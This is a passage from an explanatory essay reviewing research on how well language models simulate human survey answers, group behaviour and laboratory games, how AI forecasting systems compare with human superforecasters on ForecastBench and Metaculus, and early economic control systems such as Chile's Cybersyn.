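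Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues report on 469 effects and 119,330 participants in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (final version in *Nature*, 2026). GPT-4 predicted the effects about as accurately as the pooled forecasts of a group of people. It also did well on studies that nobody had published or posted by the time its training data ended, so it can't simply have memorised the results. In a second collection of 15 very large studies, the correlations between predicted and actual effects were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

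The predicted effects were too large, however. The economist Steve Bickley, in a commentary on the *Nature* paper, puts the overestimate at about a factor of two. If three leaflets would raise vaccination by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, a simulation with this error would predict 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is perfect, so a health department using the simulation would choose the best leaflet. But if a leaflet had to gain 4 points to be worth its cost, the department would print that leaflet even though it would gain only 3.

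Ranking messages is already useful to anyone who wants to persuade people, whether for good or bad purposes. According to Bickley, the researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could pick out the social media posts most likely to put people off COVID vaccination. A model that refuses to write such posts may still help someone choose between existing ones.

People's behaviour in everyday life seems harder to predict than their responses to survey experiments on a screen. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested an automated system on 276 field experiments from the economics literature, in which researchers changed something in people's ordinary lives. The system predicted 78% of the outcomes correctly but had trouble with experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

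A model may predict an experiment's average effect correctly and still be wrong about which people respond. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o agents in place of people. The first tests whether people take more risks in fighting an epidemic when the options are described in terms of lives lost rather than lives saved. The second tests whether people are more likely to think a military incident was deliberate when it causes more deaths, and the third tests whether people rate a proposal lower because an adversary wrote it. The agents reproduced the overall result of all three, including the lack of a clear effect in the third.

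Zhu and colleagues then checked 108 combinations of an experiment and a personal characteristic, to find out whether the same kinds of individuals responded more strongly in the human and agent populations. The two populations agreed in 91 cases, but in all of these neither showed a significant difference. Only people showed one in six cases and only agents in the other eleven, so there was no case in which both showed the same difference. The filling station in the fuel example would similarly know that a rumour increases demand, but not which drivers will come.

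Some researchers therefore want to use simulated answers only to supplement real ones. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls simulated respondents unreliable substitutes for real ones and proposes combining the model's predictions with human data. But the gain can be very small. When Zhu and colleagues had a quarter of the human responses in the individual experiments, the best way of adding simulated answers reduced the average error in the estimated effects from 0.086 to 0.085.

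### What improves with size

These studies mostly used models that are now old, so it matters whether better models make better personas. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) studied this by having models predict how groups in 17 countries and regions answered the World Values Survey, what participants chose in a large collection of psychology experiments, and how Americans in a long-running study answered in 2019, given their earlier answers going back to 1986.

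They first evaluated 85 small models that shared a design and a source of training text but were trained with different amounts of computing. On all three tasks, more computing steadily reduced the models' errors. They then evaluated 35 larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to find out how these lower errors would affect accuracy.

For opinions, the error was the divergence between the real and predicted spreads of answers, which is zero if the two are identical. If 60% of a group really say yes and a model predicts 90%, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. The lowest average divergence among the larger models was 0.23 for India and 0.48 for Myanmar, so even the best predictions had large errors.

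| Task | Best result among the 35 models | Projected effect of more computing |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions in Myanmar | Divergence of 0.48 | Near zero with about 83 times as much |
| An experiment on choosing between slot machines | 72% of choices correct | 90% with about 40 times as much |
| Americans' survey answers in 2019 | 65% correct | 70% with over 1,000 times as much |
| Slot machines with related payouts | Not reported here | No improvement found |

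The projections are only rough because they extend trends far beyond the models they are based on. The third row is the most discouraging for anyone who hopes to simulate a society's future. The best model on that task, Yi 1.5 34B, took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations to train, using the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A thousand times as much is about the size of the largest training runs that outsiders had estimated by 2025, so someone could afford it, but it would improve accuracy by only five percentage points. Ziems and colleagues expect a ceiling of about 77% if current trends continue. This fits earlier research on births and family hardship, which also found that much of what happens in people's lives is hard to predict from the usual records.

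On about a third of the psychology experiments, models showed little sign of improving with scale alone. These included experiments in which people have to notice that the payouts of different options are related, and experiments in which people differ a lot in how much they dislike risk. Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned models of several sizes on five of the experiments where scale had helped least, and in four of them the bigger models still had no clear advantage. In the fifth, which concerned differences in how people value future rewards, bigger models did perform better after fine-tuning.

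The study also found that models' performance on general tests of ability explained 60% of the variation in how well they predicted Canadian opinions, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. The relationship was stronger for regions whose biggest cities appeared more often in a sample of English web text. More computing did improve predictions for Myanmar in the controlled comparison, so the problem isn't permanent. But making models better at mathematics and general knowledge may not make them much better at imitating people in Myanmar.

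All these were base models, which had not yet had the extra training that turns a model into an assistant. Ziems and colleagues chose them because this later training tends to make the simulated answers less varied. The results therefore don't settle how well the strongest reasoning models of late 2026 would do. Those models also have other advantages, such as the ability to look up information about the people they imitate.

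Researchers also disagree about how far success in these tests extends. The psychology experiments come from a collection that Marcel Binz and colleagues used in 2025 to train a model of human choices. They said the model could predict behaviour in any experiment that can be expressed in language. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), other researchers soon criticised this claim on methodological grounds, and it remains unclear exactly what such models predict.

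### Learning about individuals from market prices

Good data on individuals are scarce, so Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals*, tried to teach a small model about individuals from aggregate data, which are plentiful. They used prediction-market prices and the news that came out as those prices moved.

A market price can arise in several ways, like the shortages that the planner in the farm and factory economy had trouble tracing to their causes. A price of 60 cents might mean that every trader thinks the event has a 60% chance, or that most are sure it will happen and the rest are sure it won't. Zhao and colleagues had the model name the main groups of traders and predict how each would react to the news and to the others before predicting the price. They trained it mainly on price movements that it predicted much better after a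 hint about which groups had caused them.

They then used the trained model, without further training, to imitate particular people. The original training had only slightly improved its accuracy at predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, from 62.4% to 63.3% on one test and from 38.9% to 42.2% on another. Giving the untrained model examples of each person's past choices worked a little better on both tests.

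The model was more useful for producing training data. Zhao and colleagues had it invent questions and answer them as 600 real people, using descriptions of those people and statistics on how the whole group had answered. They trained a second model on the results and tested it on real answers from 100 other people. Its accuracy rose from 44.5% to 60.0%. When the first model produced the data in the same way before its market training, the second model's accuracy rose only to 46.8%, so the first model had evidently learned something useful about people from that training.

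But a version trained to forecast prices without the special selection of examples was worse at imitating individuals than the original model given the same instructions. So a superintelligence that predicts totals very well, such as a country's output or election results, might still be poor at predicting how any particular family would react to losing an income.

### Companies and 8.3 billion personas

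Several companies already sell simulated people. One is Simile, which Joon Sung Park founded with Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang, two of his co-authors on the interview study. It announced $100 million in funding in February 2026. Businesses can try out decisions on its simulated customers, which are partly based on interviews. The interview study is evidence for this approach, but it tested only survey answers and short experiments, and the company's founders helped write it.

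Aaru, another start-up, builds populations of agents from demographic and other data. Aaru and the accounting firm EY say that when Aaru simulated EY's survey of wealthy investors, the median correlation with the real answers was about 90%. Even with a high correlation, the simulated percentages can be far from the real ones, as with the leaflets.

Aaru also publicly forecast the 2024 US presidential election. Its simulation had Kamala Harris narrowly ahead, but Donald Trump won. The race was close, many conventional polls also pointed the wrong way, and one election is very little evidence about any forecaster, so the error doesn't show that the method is worthless. But in this case, simulating the electorate did not reveal the result that those polls had missed.

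The largest project by number of personas is MatrAIx, which researchers at Harvard, MIT and elsewhere released in August 2026. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 8.3 billion persona records, about one for every person alive. The records don't represent actual individuals, though, and nearly all are synthetic. A program draws each persona's characteristics in turn from up to 1,290 categories, so that education depends on age, for example, and knowledge of English depends on region and first language. It also rules out contradictions, such as a native English speaker who knows no English.

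The program includes a direct link between two characteristics only where a source reports one. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves out many real connections. Suppose the people in a town who distrust the bank are mostly former workers at a factory that closed. Unless some dataset records that connection, the simulated residents who distrust the bank will be scattered across the town at random, and a simulated bank run might start in the wrong place or not at all.

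Li and colleagues released about a million of the records, of which 599,847 come from real people's biographies, reviews or survey answers. More than half of these are Wikipedia biographies, and nearly a fifth are from a survey of software developers. The team added synthetic people to bring the mixture closer to the world's population in age, region, gender and the share living in cities, but a collection that matched on all four could still have far too many celebrities and programmers.

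The paper reports running only a tiny part of this population, in 18,189 trials on eight tasks, such as asking a chatbot for a meal plan. GPT 5.5 and two Claude models played the personas. Each trial was separate, so the personas never met one another. In a further 400 trials, the agents' behaviour matched their descriptions 91.5% of the time. This figure measures how well the models follow instructions. An agent that always haggles because its description calls it thrifty would score perfectly, even if real thrifty people seldom haggle.

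The MatrAIx team calls simulation "a tool for exploration, not a replacement for real people", and recommends human studies before anyone applies the paper's conclusions to real populations. *Can we simulate the world?*, in the newsletter aiscientist, also interprets the paper's main claim as a practical one about testing products before release. Other projects have started from real people or a real country. *SocioVerse* describes what it calls a world model for social simulation, with a pool of 10 million real users. MIT Media Lab's *New paper on Limits of Agency at AAMAS 2025* describes a simulation of New Zealand's five million citizens, built with a government research institute.

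### Groups that talk and groups that play

People in a society respond to one another, so simulating a society takes more than collecting separate answers. In the simplest tests of this interaction, agents discuss something once and then decide. Zhu and colleagues put their GPT-4o agents into the same kinds of groups as the human participants. Some groups were made up of equals, and others had a leader who heard advice and then chose. They compared the human and simulated effects for each of the three experiments in both kinds of group. The effects had the same direction in five of the six comparisons, and in four they also matched in whether they were statistically significant.

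In two of the three experiments, the simulated discussions ended closer to agreement than the human ones. When judging the military incident, the agents focused on the phrase "without further information" and tended to recommend finding out more, paying less attention to the number of deaths. A simulation that understates disagreement would be especially misleading about a divided country.

Human behaviour is harder to reproduce when people can see what others did and respond over repeated rounds. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 12 freely downloadable models through classic laboratory games. In one of them, four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Every player then gets back 0.4 points for each point in the pool. If all four give everything, each ends the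 round with 32 points. A player who keeps everything while the other three give everything ends with 44, so everyone is tempted to leave the contributing to others.

People typically start by giving about half and give less as the game goes on. In another version, players can pay to take points away from others after each round, and in the best-known human experiment, people gave more under this threat.

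| | People | Simulated societies |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in the first round | About 50% of points | Close to this in 8 of 11 models |
| Giving in the tenth round | About 15% of points | Close to this in none of 11 |
| Effect of allowing punishment | Giving rises | Giving falls in 4 of 9 models |
| Cooperation in a repeated two-player dilemma | 20% to 50% of choices | Within this range in none of 12 |
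| Agreement on a shared name for something | Always reached | Usually reached in 10 of 12 |

By the tenth round, seven of the eleven models gave more than at the start and three gave exactly the same. Only Qwen3-32B gave less, and it had started at 15%. So no model started at the human level and then declined as people's giving does. A simple program whose agents base their giving on what others give matched people much better, with giving falling from 48% to 7%.

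Punishment failed to increase cooperation, though agents used it in nearly every run. Giving fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment, in one case by more than half of all the points available. Two models never punished anyone, and their giving didn't change. A government that used these simulations to decide whether to introduce fines might conclude that fines make people less cooperative.

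Bin Tareaf also checked whether the agents were responding to the game or repeating well-known results about it. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, yet people often reject offers below about a third. In a changed version, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points, so rejecting any offer below 40 earned more than accepting it. Only one model, the only one specially trained in reasoning, set its limit at 40. Among the others, Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is close to the usual human limit in the ordinary game. Another model accepted 10 points when rejecting the offer would have earned it 40.

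The reasoning model's success doesn't mean it would imitate people better, because people often don't make the best move. A model that works out the best move might play better but imitate people less accurately, unless it also predicts their mistakes.

Some behaviour depended on details that should not matter. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Asking another model to reason step by step reduced its cooperation by 99 points.

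All 12 models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, the largest had 32 billion parameters, and those with an optional reasoning mode had it switched off. Much stronger models might do better, and human data can also help. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) built agents using people's choices in a few related games. These agents predicted people's play in 1,500 new games better than standard theories or agents without the human data did. But that result concerns people's initial play, where Bin Tareaf's agents also came closest to human behaviour.

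### From eight agents to a city

Adding agents can change the outcome even if each agent behaves exactly as before. In *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) explain this by splitting a social influence into *q*, the share of decisions it reaches, and Δ, how much it changes each of those decisions. The total effect is *q* × Δ, or the sum of such products if there are several influences. Population size often affects *q* but not Δ.

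When people help only those who have helped them, cooperation depends on meeting the same partners again. If everyone in a group of 20 meets one random partner a day, two particular people meet about every 19 days. In a town of 5,000, they meet about once in 14 years, far too rarely for either to return a favour. In Wu and Xiao's simulations with simple rules, this kind of cooperation collapsed when groups reached somewhere between 20 and 40 agents, but it survived when the same partners kept meeting.

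Gossip becomes less effective in larger groups for a similar reason. In another simulation, each cheated agent told four others chosen at random. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions in which the agent had heard relevant gossip fell from 75% to about 1%. Posting the reports on a public record kept that share near 93%. The group size at which gossip stopped working was proportional to the number of agents who heard each report times how long they remembered it, so doubling either would double that size.

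The same thing happened with language models. In a society of eight agents, one cheat set off ten acts of punishment, some in response to earlier ones. In a society of 64, the agents had 945 opportunities to punish and never did. Wu and Xiao studied how simulations change with size. They had no human participants, so their work can't show whether the agents responded as people would.

This is another reason simulating only a sample may not be enough. If gossip matters, a simulated village of a thousand can't represent a city of a million, because a report that everyone in the village hears might reach almost nobody in the city. The designers would have to know how information travels in the real city and build that in. In a related argument for simulating New Zealand at full size, MIT Media Lab says that smaller simulations miss how behaviour and disease affect each other during an epidemic.

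The wording of prompts also changed the results. When a prompt told agents only how many others had complained about someone, Wu and Xiao detected no difference between five complaints in a population of 40 and five in a population of 1,000. When the prompt also gave the percentage, population size affected the results. Models' behaviour could also change under the same product name. In one case, the share of agents who gave to a stranger rose from about 60% to 93% within days. The direction of an effect tended to be more stable across such changes than the level was.

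Simulated drivers could therefore give the council in the fuel example some help. In Canada, they might give a fair idea of what people would think of a 20-litre limit when the council first announced it, but they would be a much weaker guide in Myanmar. In any country, they would be a weak guide to what happened later that day, once drivers had seen the queue and heard what their neighbours were doing, or to whether fines for hoarding would shorten or lengthen the queue. The council would learn more about these effects by sending someone to observe the filling station.

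## How well AI systems forecast events

An AI system can forecast an election by estimating a probability directly from polls, past results and news, without simulating the voters. After the election, it can check how good the estimate was. In mid-2025 AI systems were still much less accurate than professional forecasters, but by late 2026 the best systems were about as accurate.

### The Brier score

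The Brier score is the squared error from the earlier election example, and lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a government will fall by June and it does, the result counts as 1 and the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the government survives, the result counts as 0 and the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely and says so has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 100% or hedging to 60% worsens the expected score to 0.20.

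A single forecast is weak evidence of skill, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% predictions fail about one time in five. Average scores over many questions are more informative, but they depend on how hard the questions were. Anyone can score well on questions with near-certain answers, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Comparing forecasters fairly therefore requires giving them the same questions or adjusting their scores for difficulty.

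### How a forecasting system works

Most AI forecasters are language models with a program around them that organises the research. The program might first split the question about the government into smaller ones, such as when the next confidence vote is and how often governments with so few seats have survived one. It then searches for current information, discards what is old or irrelevant, has one or more models draft several forecasts, and combines them.

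Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system of this kind that they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several agents research the question independently, and each chooses its next search based on what it has already found. Their answers can differ a lot because one agent may miss a key fact or start from the wrong historical comparison.

Averaging the answers removes much of this instability. Alur and colleagues tried having a language model read all the forecasts and choose a final number, but this was less accurate than the plain average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results from a supervisor that looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. If four agents give about 60% and a fifth gives 95% on the assumption that a coalition partner has resigned, the supervisor can check whether the partner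 did resign.

The last step corrects for language models' tendency to hedge too much towards 50%. They might forecast 60%, for instance, when the evidence supports 85%. One simple correction is to raise the odds to a power. Squaring them turns 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) into 69% and 80% (4 to 1) into 94%, but leaves 50% unchanged.

For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander had a system from the company FutureSearch estimate the chance that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and put the chance at 7%. A system from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, though all three could be wrong.

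The forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He works with Preseen, whose system read Amharic election results in the Ethiopian election board's documents to answer one question. A year earlier, he had doubted that such systems could compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks people often use judgment in place of analysis they don't have time to do. The systems still have flaws, including overconfidence, mistakes with probability and trouble opening some web pages.

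### ForecastBench in July 2026

The best-known comparison with superforecasters is ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in their training data. Half its questions are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and these more often concern one-off events.

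In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in a test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters. This means that if they were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

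Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no identified system had done before. On dataset questions, AI systems had matched the superforecasters in May, and by July a preliminary leaderboard ranked 17 entries above them.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the human forecasts are old. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters each made forecasts only once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had been resolved. The AI systems answered different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their questions and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. Cassi's was −0.0220 on its own questions.

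This adjustment is fair only if beating the market by a given amount was equally hard in 2024 and 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute says that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and that the results fit parity better than they fit AI superiority. It planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026 but had apparently published no results from it by early December.

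### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly in *Not So Fast*. It argues that the 2024 test left out much of what makes superforecasters good, because they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Normally they discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news comes in. The company also thinks that many of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are really dataset questions.

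As a reader of an earlier post by the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out, the comparison also favoured the humans by setting a single AI forecast against a crowd's median, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast. This objection is weaker for systems such as Cassi's, which combine several models' forecasts.

Good Judgment's most serious criticism is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench's prompts include the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. A system that repeats an accurate price will score well even if it has no other information about the event.

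Dominus measured how well a forecaster would score by copying. ForecastBench publishes scores as (1 − √*B*) × 100, where *B* is the Brier score after adjustment for difficulty. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores about 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own simple models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
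| Copying the price exactly | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The simple models would have scored better by copying the market price they were given than by adjusting it. Cassi and the superforecasters both scored well above what copying the price would have achieved, so copying can't explain all of Cassi's success. The superforecasters also had the price, and one wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right.

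Dominus then tested 527 forecasters individually, and 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few would otherwise look skilled by luck. Cassi and the superforecasters passed a test without this correction, which Dominus considers fair because other people had already singled them out. That argument is good for the superforecasters, who were always the human standard, but weaker for Cassi, which the institute had picked because of its position on the same leaderboard.

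The test is also harder than Dominus's summary suggests. The summary refers to the price the forecasters were shown, but the adjusted scores use the market price on the day the forecast was due, which was ten days newer and more accurate. When Dominus compared published scores with the older price, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries did no better than copying that price would have. The other 69 did better, though some of those may have been lucky.

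A forecaster can be less accurate than a prediction market and still add information to the market price. On 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market, Alur and colleagues found that their system was slightly less accurate than the price, but combining the two was more accurate than the price alone. The system's errors must have differed enough from the market's to cancel some of them out.

Good Judgment's preferred evidence is a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions. The AI system only matched the market, and its explanations cited market trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut, while the market probability was in the low 90s. They were right, but a forecaster who said 92% would have had a Brier score of 0.0064, compared with their 0, so one meeting is very little evidence of better judgment. Good Judgment says superforecasters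 have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which would be much better evidence.

### Ten bots against ten professionals

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids relying on old human forecasts by giving professional forecasters and AI systems ("bots") the same questions in the same season. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. In spring 2026, Metaculus chose the ten bots that did best on questions the professionals didn't answer. It then compared the bots' combined forecasts with those of ten professionals on 99 other questions.

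On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability they gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well. If the professionals gave the outcome 80%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 65%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it 79%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
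|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the spring result, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer one. The summer gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead in these contests when it replied to the ForecastBench announcement in July, before Metaculus had published either of the 2026 results.

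A statistical tie does not rule out a real difference. The spring confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals could have been somewhat better, or the bots slightly better. The professionals had the higher score on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

Individual bots have not caught up with the professionals as much as the bot team has. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals in spring, worse than a team of a few good bots. Adding weak bots lowered the team's score, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08.

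An AI has also won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September. The Cup is a seasonal contest open to people and bots. In July, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. The contest has about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on who finishes first, and de Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches.

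### Predicting how markets react to news

These contests test forecasts of what will happen. The social world model that Yu and colleagues built predicts how a market's belief will change after a piece of news. Its transition formula is

*s*ₜ₊₁ ~ *P*( · | *s*ₜ, *e*ₜ).

Here *s*ₜ is the state on day *t*, which consists of a question's text and its recent daily prices, and *e*ₜ is a news event. The formula works like the bakery's transition function, with a news event in place of the baker's action.

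Nobody records which news story moved a price. On a typical day there were 10 to 13 candidate stories for each question, and most had nothing to do with the movement. Yu and colleagues therefore used a large language model to label the causes in hindsight. They gave it the candidate stories and the prices before and after the movement, and it estimated how likely each story was to be the cause, with "no story" as one of the options.

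They then trained two smaller models on these labels. The first predicts which story will move the price, without seeing the later price, and the second predicts how far a given story will move it. Suppose a contract on an interest-rate rise costs 40 cents. The first model gives a central banker's speech a 50% chance of moving the price, a jobs report 20%, and neither 30%. If the second model predicts a rise of 12 cents from the speech and a fall of 5 cents from the report, the forecast is 40 + 0.5 × 12 − 0.2 × 5 = 45 cents. For a what-if question, the user skips the first model and supplies an event directly.

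The benchmark SWM-Bench has 12,789 examples from more than 3,200 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket. Training used examples from before November 2025, and testing used later ones. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a price would rise, fall or stay about the same.

| Test examples | Social world model | GPT-5.5 | Best method using prices only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, all | 58.9% | 56.4% | 54.9% |
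| Kalshi, where hindsight found a news cause | 84.5% | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Polymarket, all | 53.5% | 33.7% | 59.2% |
| Polymarket, where hindsight found a news cause | 68.5% | 53.4% | 58.4% |

The 84.5% figure is impressive for a model with 8 billion parameters, but it covers only about a fifth of the Kalshi examples, and the researchers selected those after seeing how the prices moved. A trader would not know in advance which days they were. Across all the Kalshi examples, the model's average error was about as large as if it had predicted no change.

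The labels are uncertain. The largest labelling model attributed 11.9% of price movements to news, while a smaller one attributed 47.8%. One label attributed a fall in a contract on the cryptocurrency Ethereum to an article that said Ethereum was trading flat. The same article was labelled as the cause of movements in other Ethereum contracts, whichever way they moved. The model may therefore have learned partly to pick out stories on the right subject, rather than only those that change people's minds.

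Results were worse on Polymarket, where 42% of large price movements later reversed, compared with 17% on Kalshi. Yu and colleagues suspect that more of Polymarket's movements come from automated trading than from news. A model of how people react to events has little basis for predicting prices when they move mostly in response to other trades.

### Is there room above the best humans?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because irreducible error leaves little room for improvement. The 2026 results, in which AI matched people, don't refute this prediction. AI would be expected to match people if they were already near the limit, but also to match them briefly if it were on its way to surpassing them.

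The change from −1.25 in spring to −0.26 in summer is too small to distinguish a plateau from continued progress. A contest this size would also be unlikely to detect a small AI advantage. The spring interval extends about 3.6 points either side of the average, and narrowing it to 1 point either side would take roughly 13 times as many questions, or about 1,300. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicts that the answer will be fairly clear by mid-2027 and decisive a year later.

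Neither contest tests exactly what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Their claim is about geopolitics, whereas Metaculus also asks about things like Tesla deliveries, and they mention teams of people with simple automated tools. Human forecasters may also keep improving, since de Neufville says that the top ones already use AI for research.

There is some evidence that forecasts can still improve a little on market prices. Combining the Bridgewater system's forecasts with a busy market's price was more accurate than using the price alone, so some of the error in that price was avoidable. Kalshi's prices may also have had avoidable errors, since one start-up founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million there in seven months. But he did not expect to repeat that return, because his system had already taken the easy profits and similar systems were competing for the rest.

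### From single questions to a whole society

Even an AI system that scored much better on these contests would still be far from modelling society. A contest question has an exact wording, a deadline and usually a short list of possible answers, and somebody has already decided that it is worth asking. Half of ForecastBench's market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders consider them nearly settled.

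Accurate forecasts of separate events also don't establish how likely those events are to happen together. Suppose each of two banks has a 10% chance of failing this year. The chance that both fail is 1% if the failures are independent, but it could be 10% if the same shock would cause both. A forecaster could give the right probability for each bank without knowing which case applies, and the difference matters a great deal to a finance ministry. With ten banks, there are 1,024 possible combinations of failures and survivals.

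Conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, are harder still. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions in November 2026.

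A correct conditional forecast can also mislead someone deciding what to do. Suppose the council in the fuel example has records for 100 days, 20 of them with a rumour of a shortage. The council limited purchases on 16 of the rumour days, and the station ran dry on 8 of those. On the 4 rumour days without a limit, the station ran dry on 3. The other 80 days had no rumour and no limit, and the station never ran dry.

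The station therefore ran dry on 50% of days with a limit and on under 4% of days without one. A forecaster who reported those figures would be accurate, but the council might conclude that limits cause shortages. On days with rumours, the risk was 50% with a limit and 75% without one. Even that comparison could mislead if the council skipped the limit only when the rumours were worst.

An AI forecaster can separate many more such factors than a person could, and ten yes-or-no factors would give it 1,024 situations to consider. Someone still has to think of the right factors, and the answer is hard to check for a real society. Alexander describes a plan by the Forecasting Research Institute to use Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. This would show whether a system can tell causes from coincidences, though in a world far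 simpler than ours.

Another problem with long-range questions is that contests can't yet score them. Metaculus prompts its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice over a few weeks but can mislead over decades. If a government has a constant 2% chance of falling each month, it has a 98% chance of surviving the next month but less than a 1% chance of surviving 20 years.

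The usual methods have done especially badly at predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. AI solved one within months. A forecast of what a society will be like in 2040 has to allow for many such discoveries, and for what people do with them.

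## How well AI can model and manage parts of an economy

A government trying to prevent a food shortage has to know how harvests, wages, prices and deliveries affect one another, and it has to act on that knowledge in time. Even good forecasts of separate events don't provide that knowledge. People were trying to build systems to model and manage parts of an economy decades before language models existed.

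### Cybersyn, World3 and the Living Earth Simulator

In 1971 Salvador Allende's government in Chile was nationalising firms faster than it could learn to run them. It brought in the British management theorist Stafford Beer to design a control system, which became known as Cybersyn. Engineers chose a few key figures for each factory, such as stocks of raw materials and the share of workers absent. Factories sent these figures to Santiago by telex, and software on a single mainframe checked them for signs of trouble.

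The software had to distinguish a random bad day from the start of a trend. Suppose about 5% of a mill's workers are usually absent. One day at 8% may mean nothing, but 7%, 8% and 9% on successive days should produce a warning. Warnings went to the mill first, and reached the central government only if the problem was serious or lasted too long. The government therefore didn't need a detailed model of each mill. Beer's team also worked on a simulator of the whole economy for testing policies, but it never got beyond early trials.

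The best-known success of Chile's Cybersyn project came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike. Officials used the telex network to locate supplies and working trucks, and kept food moving into the capital with about 200 trucks. Fast communication between people contributed more to this success than the statistical software did. According to the historian Eden Medina, by May 1973 the system covered, at least partly, about a quarter of the nationalised firms, and these firms earned about half of the nationalised sector's revenue. The military coup that September ended the project before anyone could tell whether it improved production. A Soviet plan for a national computer network, begun in 1962, made less progress because the leadership refused the necessary funding in 1970.

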